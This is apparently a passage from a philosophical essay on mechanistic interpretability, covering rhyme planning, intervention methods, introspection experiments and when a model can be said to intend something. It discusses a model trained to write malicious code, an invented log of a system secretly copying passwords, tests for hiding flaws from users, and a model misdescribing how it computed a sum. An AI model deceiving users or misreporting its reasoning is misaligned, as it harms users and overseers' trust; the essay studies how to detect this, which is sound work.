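The "rabbit" state meets the conditions for saying that a motor intention caused a movement about as well as anything in the motor system does. It specified an outcome before the model had produced any of the line, and intervening on it changed the outcome. The specified outcome seems to have mattered more than the exact pattern of activations, since the "green" feature still worked even though it came from a different poem. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, much as someone's purpose in picking up a cup affects how they grasp it.

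Hanna and Ameisen observe that features of this kind seem simply to represent a word and are not specific to planning. This need not prevent the "rabbit" state from being a plan. A motor representation counts as a motor intention only because of its role in a movement, and the "rabbit" state would similarly count as a plan because of its effect on the rest of the line.

If the state has content, this content is imperative, like a shopping list. When "green" spoils a rhyme, the inserted state has not misdescribed anything, so Harding's test for misrepresentation does not apply directly. The closest equivalent is that the poem goes wrong in the way the state specifies. When the line ended with another word, the state was unsatisfied rather than false.

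But a motor intention also keeps guiding a movement after it has started, so a reach can recover from a bump. Researchers could test for something similar by replacing a word in the middle of the model's line with one that leads toward a different ending, then checking whether the model adjusts the rest of the line to end with "rabbit". If it does, and suppressing the "rabbit" state prevents this, the comparison with a motor intention would be much stronger.

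### Does the result hold in other models?

Anthropic has not released Haiku's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) instead tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between the activations for first lines ending in one sound and those ending in another, then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token. One model had ended a line about a bird with "where true joy will sing". After the researchers steered it towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

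They also checked whether the intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model predict that word again. It produced the new rhyme for steered lines about as often as it produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines, so the intervention must have changed the earlier words to suit the new ending.

Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The difference matters because changing the state at the last word may be like changing the word the model has just read. The model would then produce a rhyme for the new word when one was due, whether or not it had selected one in advance. The changes in the middle of the line show that the required sound influences the output early, but they don't show that the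 model has stored a particular word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether a language model's internal state at a line break carries information about the coming rhyme, and separately whether the model uses that information. In the largest models they studied from three families, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, probes could predict the rhyme from this state. They then replaced the state with one from a run that required a different rhyme. Up to 63% of lines switched to the new rhyme in Gemma, but almost none did in Qwen and Llama, although replacing the state at the last word of the first line was highly effective in both. The state at the line break in Qwen and Llama therefore carries information about the rhyme that the models barely use at that position.

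In the Gemma model, control passes from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, but chance would not easily explain the contrast with the other two models.

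Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition of planning, in which a state must cause the model to produce a later word or concept and also cause it to produce earlier words that prepare for it. They found such planning over short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces "accountant". In a Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters, removing the features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". When models failed to choose "an", making these features five times stronger often corrected the error, while strengthening random features did not.

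Hanna and Ameisen point out that the models also choose "is" in preparation for "1", as in "there is 1 dog left". This is much less likely to be a stored phrase than "an accountant", which a sceptic could say the model stores as a single unit. However, they also found that when the models completed couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported a replication in two small models, but corrected this in July 2026. The intervention works at the final token of the prompt, when only the rhyme is missing from the line, but has no effect at the line break. A state that takes effect one step before the output is more like a motor command than an intention.

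The evidence from Gemma-3-27B makes the claim about Haiku more credible, because other researchers using different methods found that a state at the line break controls the rhyme. But only some models seem to learn this, and neither size nor the ability to rhyme is enough to produce it.

### More than one way to divide up a network

The features in these studies depend partly on the researchers' choices. If researchers allow more features, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Jacopin used two sets of features for the same model. In the set of about 426,000, he worked with features for groups of words that rhyme, such as "about" and "shout". In the set of 2.5 million, each rhyme word had its own feature. So it is unclear whether the model's state means "a word that rhymes with shout" or "the word about".

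Williams and colleagues reply that a network need not have a single correct decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level, and choose a level according to what they want to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold instead that each network has a unique underlying explanation. On their view, an account that predicts every output is still unfaithful if its intermediate steps do not match the network's activations.

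The pluralist reply works when two decompositions agree about what every intervention would do, but the sets of features in this case suggest different predictions. Researchers could test these by inserting the state into different lines. If the state specifies only a sound, the network should produce whichever rhyming word fits each line best, but if it specifies a word, the network should produce that word even where another rhyme would fit better. Hu and colleagues also point to evidence that when researchers retrain the feature-finding network from scratch, individual features may change but the subspaces they occupy (the broader sets of directions in the activations) can be reproduced, which makes claims about those subspaces safer than claims about a single feature.

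### When the mapping does the work

A flexible enough mapping between a hypothesis and a network can make almost any hypothesis fit. Suppose a network multiplies three numbers, and one of its early states is just a copy of the input. A researcher claims that this state stores the product of the first two numbers, and uses a mapping that computes this product from the copied numbers. To test the claim on the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher inserts the product from (4, 5, 6), which the mapping does by changing the stored 1 and 2 to 4 and 5. Later layers multiply 4, 5 and 3 and output 60, as the hypothesis predicts. The test succeeds even though the network had not yet multiplied anything at the early state, because the mapping did the multiplication.

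One remedy, which Harding suggests, is to restrict the mapping to linear probes, which weight and add the activations, and to choose the smallest probe that succeeds. A linear mapping cannot multiply two stored numbers, so this restriction would exclude the false hypothesis. There is some evidence that networks often store information in a linear form, but Harding treats the restriction as a working assumption that could be wrong for a particular network.

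Requiring the mapping to be linear wouldn't help with the network that adds, because a linear mapping can add. If one of the network's states simply copied the three numbers, swapping could seem to show that it stored the sum of the first two, the last two, or the first and third, depending on the mapping. A better safeguard is to apply the same method where the hypothesis should fail, such as to the raw input or to a network with random connections. If the swaps succeed there too, they are evidence about the mapping and not about what the network has learned. It would also help to check whether a probe can still recover the first number separately. If it can, the state may contain the numbers without the network having added them.

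### States a network never normally enters

An intervention can also create a state that would never occur otherwise. In another experiment, to switch Haiku from finding antonyms to finding synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to insert features at six times their normal activation, which they called an "unnatural strength". An output produced this way may show what the model can do but not how it normally works, much as a strong electric current in the motor cortex may produce a movement by a route that the brain doesn't otherwise use.

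Activation patching reduces this problem because the inserted state comes from a real run, but the resulting combination of states may still be unnatural. When Ma and Rui replaced the state at the line break, the new state specified one rhyme while the state at the preceding word still specified another. Researchers can check whether the altered activations fall within the range that occurs in normal text, and whether the effect grows smoothly as the change gets larger. Comparing the change with random changes of the same size can show that its effect is specific, as it did in the experiments on "a" and "an", but can't show that the altered state is natural.

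A lack of effect can be misleading too. After researchers remove an attention head, later components may partly compensate, so the output can stay the same even if the head was doing something important. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of a frontal motor area predicts the movement. In an experiment that Li and others published in 2016, briefly silencing one half disrupted this activity, but it quickly recovered. When the researchers silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Silencing one half alone might have suggested that it was dispensable, but the comparison showed that either half could restore the other's activity.

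### What carries over from the motor system

Experimenters have far better access to an artificial network than to a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe every activation exactly, intervene at any point with arbitrary precision, and repeat an experiment perfectly. In the motor system, setting the forward model's prediction to 12 cm while changing nothing else was only a thought experiment, but the equivalent is routine in a network. This access removes many practical doubts, such as whether a magnetic pulse also startled someone, but researchers still have to work out which activations correspond to a prediction, and changing a state's content still always changes its vehicle as well.

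On Shea's account, a state's content depends partly on the system's tasks. The designers of a network know exactly which measure of success its training used, which makes its functions easier to identify. But language models first learn to predict text and then go through further training with different aims, and Harding notes that people also use them for tasks that nobody trained them for. We may therefore have to specify the task before we can call a state mistaken. For example, a model that ends a couplet in "green" may have failed to rhyme but correctly predicted the text of a poet who had stopped rhyming.

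The main difference is that a language model may have no body to control. The forward model's prediction is about the woman's hand, which is in a definite place whatever her brain represents. It is less clear whether a "rabbit" feature is about rabbits, the word "rabbit", or texts in which that word tends to appear. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is an easier case because the model's own output corresponds to the hand, and we can check whether the line ends with that word.

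But the language model has no obvious need for a comparator. The woman's motor system needs one because feedback from her arm is late and noisy, while each word that a language model produces becomes part of its input immediately and exactly. A network that controls a robot arm also gets late and noisy feedback, so it would be a better place to look for a forward model.

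## Does an internal state of a neural network show what the whole system intends?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied a language model whose training had disposed it to write malicious code. They found representations of the words "secretly" and "trick" in its activations, which they called internal signatures of the model's intentions. These representations are states of one part of the model, so finding them does not by itself show that the model as a whole intended to deceive its users.

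An internal state can represent trickery without being an intention to trick anyone. The same activity might occur because a user is trying to trick the model, because the model is continuing a crime novel, or because it has classified its own code as the kind that tricks people. Even a state that guides behaviour need not be an intention of the whole system. The woman's motor system specifies how wide her fingers should open to grasp her cup, but she does not intend any particular width. Bennett and Hacker complained that neuroscientists ascribe to parts of the brain what only a person can have. Researchers who study neural networks risk the reverse error of ascribing to the whole system what is true only of a part.

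The evidence from internal states may also be weaker than it looks. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that neuroscientists have long struggled to infer cognitive functions from neural recordings. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's replies is deceptive, and a pattern appears in 90% of the deceptive replies and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 replies, the pattern will appear in 90 deceptive ones and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the replies with the pattern are deceptive. Testing whether the deception stops when the pattern is removed would give better evidence, though it still would not show what the pattern does.

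### What would play the role of the person?

The woman is clearly the one who has the intention, but with a language model, it could be the trained network, one running conversation, or the character that the model presents to users.

The trained network is the obvious thing to ascribe lasting attitudes to. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. A person believes Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and a network could similarly store a belief in its connection strengths. If a model tends to write malicious code in many conversations, it seems right to ascribe the tendency to the network. But the same network can run thousands of conversations at once. It may be hiding a flaw in one user's program while helping another user find one, so if every aim belonged to the network, it would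 have many conflicting intentions at the same time.

A plan such as ending a line with "rabbit" exists only in the activations of one conversation, which makes the conversation a better candidate for intentions of that kind. The main objection is that a conversation doesn't last. In their invited commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues note that a conversation does not change the model's long-term connections, and they think the model probably lacks any sense of being a continuing self. This is a good reason not to call a conversation a person, but a weaker reason to deny that it can involve an intention, since the woman's intention to pick up her cup lasts only seconds.

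Users talk to a character, a helpful assistant whose part the model learns to write during further training. Gurnee and colleagues found that after this training, the assistant's reactions to a message, such as concern about safety, were present in the model's activations while it was still reading the message. When the model played some other character, the word "fictional" appeared in its activations. Training therefore seems to connect some internal states to the assistant in particular. But a character may have intentions only within a story. Shakespeare deceived nobody by writing a play in which Iago deceives Othello. If a model writes dialogue for a swindler, an internal state that represents a trick may represent only what the swindler wants.

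There may also be nothing that plays the role of the person. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers reserve personal explanations for rational, reflective agents who can be held responsible, which seems to exclude infants and animals as well as artificial systems. Most cognitive scientists apply them to any individual cognitive system. On the stricter view, nobody intends the malicious code, although it has causes and would do just as much damage.

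The encyclopedia also describes a less demanding test, under which a capacity belongs to the whole if it is suitably integrated into the whole's behaviour. By this test, different attitudes could belong to different candidates. For example, a stored fact might belong to the network, while a plan for the next line might belong to the conversation.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as belief or desire towards a proposition (something that can be true or false). Researchers who find the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system cannot tell from this alone whether the concepts are part of "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if they find the whole proposition, the system might believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

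His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move. Two invented logs show why this would help with the malicious code:

| Log of a deceptive system | Log of an honest system |
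|---|---|
| Judgement: this code copies the user's passwords | Judgement: this code copies the user's passwords |
| Judgement: the user will not read the code | Judgement: the user has not noticed this |
| Goal: the user does not find out | Goal: the user finds out |

The concepts "secretly" and "trick" could be active in both systems.

The proposal develops a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Although nobody has all the physical facts about a person, researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network. They lack a complete theory of how those facts determine the network's attitudes. Chalmers expects such a theory to combine the information a state carries with how the system uses it. One principle about use is that, roughly, a system desires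 an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

Current methods are better at finding belief-like states than goals. To train a probe, researchers need to know the right answers, which is easy for the position of a piece on a board but hard for what a system wants. A method by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt can detect that a model represents Greg as living in Italy. It finds the names and countries, then determines which names go with which countries. Chalmers knows of no comparable method for goals. He points out that a feature labelled "sycophancy" may be active whenever a model flatters someone, even if the model doesn't have flattery as a goal or lacks the concept entirely.

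The most common objection is that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that researchers can instead attribute "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This reply avoids the dispute about minds but weakens the conclusion. If a model has the goal of deceiving users only in this sense, we can use the goal to predict its behaviour, but we cannot blame the model as we would blame a person.

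Another objection is that content depends partly on a system's surroundings, so inspecting the network cannot reveal all of it. Chalmers suggests including facts about the surroundings where they are known, or settling for the part of the content that depends only on internal states. He accepts that human categories may need refining, and that a sophisticated system might evade the log. He does not resolve whose attitudes the log should list. If a model writes both sides of an argument, the log would contain two opposed sets of goals, and we would need to decide whether either set belonged to anything outside the text.

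### How did the model add 36 and 59?

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of rhyme planning, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, and another identified that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Later features combined the two results to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

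The simplest reading is that this report was false, but the model may instead have answered at a different level of explanation. People who do sums in their heads don't describe what their neurons are doing, and carrying is a correct way to show that the answer is 95.

An account at another level must still describe something that happened at that level. A pupil who carries the 1 goes through steps that affect her answer, and her account of them can be true although it leaves out her neurons. The model wrote no such steps before it answered, and the researchers found none inside it. An intervention could test this further. Suppose we change the state for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to the one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 0", without affecting the estimate of the sum. If the model works by carrying, it should answer 86, because there is no longer a 1 to carry. If it combines the new last digit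 with an estimate of about 92, it should answer 96, the nearest number ending in 6.

The report therefore justifies the answer well but misdescribes how the model reached it. Similarly, a model's account of its intentions might make sense of the code it wrote but have nothing to do with what caused it to write that code.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

A report is evidence about an internal state only if the state influences the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for this influence by changing a model's internal state. To obtain a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations in another conversation, a technique called concept injection.

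In one experiment, Lindsey told models that a thought might have been injected and asked whether they detected one. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same concepts did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, with the concept "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

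In another experiment, closer to the question of intention, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and put a random word, such as "bread", in the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the answer. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind.

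Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model denied intending the word significantly less often when the matching concept was injected than when nothing or an unrelated concept was. The effect was greatest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and depended on injecting the concept slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting it after the answer, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not simply replaced the text.

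Lindsey did not count a reply as disowning the word if the model first claimed that it had meant the word and then withdrew the claim. This makes the result less clear, because some of the replies that counted in favour of the effect may have been quite hesitant.

Follow-up work has focused on whether models can detect injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, again found moderate detection rates with no false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant. The paper reports that detection relies on many components and cannot be explained by a single direction in the activations. Suppressing the directions involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50%. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication. It also does not test whether models can tell which words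 they meant to say.

In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Lindsey confuses introspection with detecting an outside signal. The objection is reasonable for the first experiment, where the model may only have detected something unusual. It is less convincing for the second, because the injected concept made the model treat the inserted word as normal.

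### Is this a comparator?

Lindsey suggests that a circuit in the model checks whether the word in the answer is consistent with the model's earlier activations, which include a prediction of what it was about to output. This resembles a comparator of intended and actual output. A language model could use a comparator to detect whether it produced the last word itself, though it does not need one to identify the word. Lindsey points out that this would help a model resist users who put words in its answers to get around its safeguards.

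The experiment changes the model's earlier state while leaving its output the same, and the model's report of agency changes too. Researchers have not managed this with the human sense of agency. But the model reports agency only when asked, and nothing suggests that it uses the comparison to correct its words as it writes. The report is also a judgement of agency, not evidence of a feeling.

Wegner and Wheatley's theory of apparent mental causation fits the results about equally well. As in their experiment with the cursor and the swan, a matching thought increased reported intention only if it came before the action. The model may have inferred from that thought that it meant to say "bread", or the injection may have made the word seem a natural response to the sentence.

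Researchers could separate these explanations by injecting a pattern recorded while the model was reading about bread but about to say something else. If the model still accepted the word, any earlier representation of bread would seem to be enough for acceptance. If it accepted the word only with a pattern recorded when it was about to say "bread", that would favour the explanation that it compares the word with a planned output.

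People make similar mistakes. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and others, which Dehaene and colleagues cite, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants missed most of the swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Invented reasons like these make a system's explanations poor evidence of its intentions, but they do not show that it has none.

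### States a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the states that are available for such reports. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces then or later:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t)

Here h is the list of activations at a token, and t′ is t or a later token. The average is over many tokens in 1,000 texts. Applying J to an activation, and then the model's usual output step, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say that word at some point, even if the model is about to say something else. The J-space consists of combinations of a few such word patterns.

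When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" scored highly just before the answer. Replacing the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby". Further tests divided the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the outside part was swapped.

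The lens picks out states by their effects on words, so some connection with verbal reports is expected. These states' role in reasoning is more surprising. When researchers suppressed the model's J-space, it still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Dehaene and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish.

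This is some evidence that states in the J-space are better integrated than most, and so are better candidates for attitudes of the whole system. But the Spanish example also shows that the whole system may not have one consistent attitude. The model's answers suggest that it believes the text is French, while its writing suggests otherwise. Similarly, Flanagan and Beltzner's participants lifted two cubes with equal force while judging one to be heavier.

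The lens is also limited in what it can show about deception because it finds only single words. It can show that "trick" is active, but not who is tricking whom, or whether the model intends the trick or is warning against it.

### What would justify ascribing an intention?

An autonomist such as McDowell would not accept any pattern of activations as proof of an intention. On this view, to establish an intention we would have to show that the model could respond to reasons and that its conduct made sense in light of its reasons. The pattern would at most help explain how the model was able to write the code.

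Functionalists such as Lycan could accept that the model intends to deceive the user if the internal state had the right role. The state would have to combine with beliefs about the user, lead the model to choose suitable means, and persist until the model succeeded or gave up. Finding "trick" in the activations does not show that the state has this role, but further experiments could.

Rupert denies that there is a separate personal level, so he would put the state into a single causal model with everything else that affects the code. He could still ascribe intentions, but he would not think there was anything more to discover about which level they belong to. The important question for him is whether including an intention in the model improves its predictions.

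Functionalists and Rupert could therefore agree on many tests. One hypothesis they could test is that a model intends to keep a user from noticing a flaw in her program.

| Change | If the model intends to hide the flaw | If the state only marks the code as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| The user says she reads every line | The model hides the flaw more carefully | The model has no reason to change its method |
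| Another program removes the misleading comments | The model finds another way to mislead her | The model does not look for a substitute |
| Researchers remove the state | The model stops hiding the flaw but can still program | The model may still hide the flaw |
| Researchers add the state to an honest conversation | The model starts hiding flaws in ways that suit the new program | The model may mention tricks or call the code suspicious |

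No single result would be decisive, since a model could, for example, have learned to write less obvious flaws for expert users without representing any goal. But if the same state controlled all these changes in unfamiliar programs, an intention would be the simplest explanation. An autonomist would also want to know whether the model could give its reasons, and whether a good objection to them would change its behavior.

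Similar tests could help to show what has the intention. If the model stopped hiding flaws whenever it played a different character, that would suggest the intention belongs to the original character. If it hid them whatever character it played, but only after something in a particular conversation gave it a motive, the conversation would be a better candidate for having the intention. If it hid flaws from the start of every conversation, we would have good reason to ascribe at least a standing disposition to hide them to the network.
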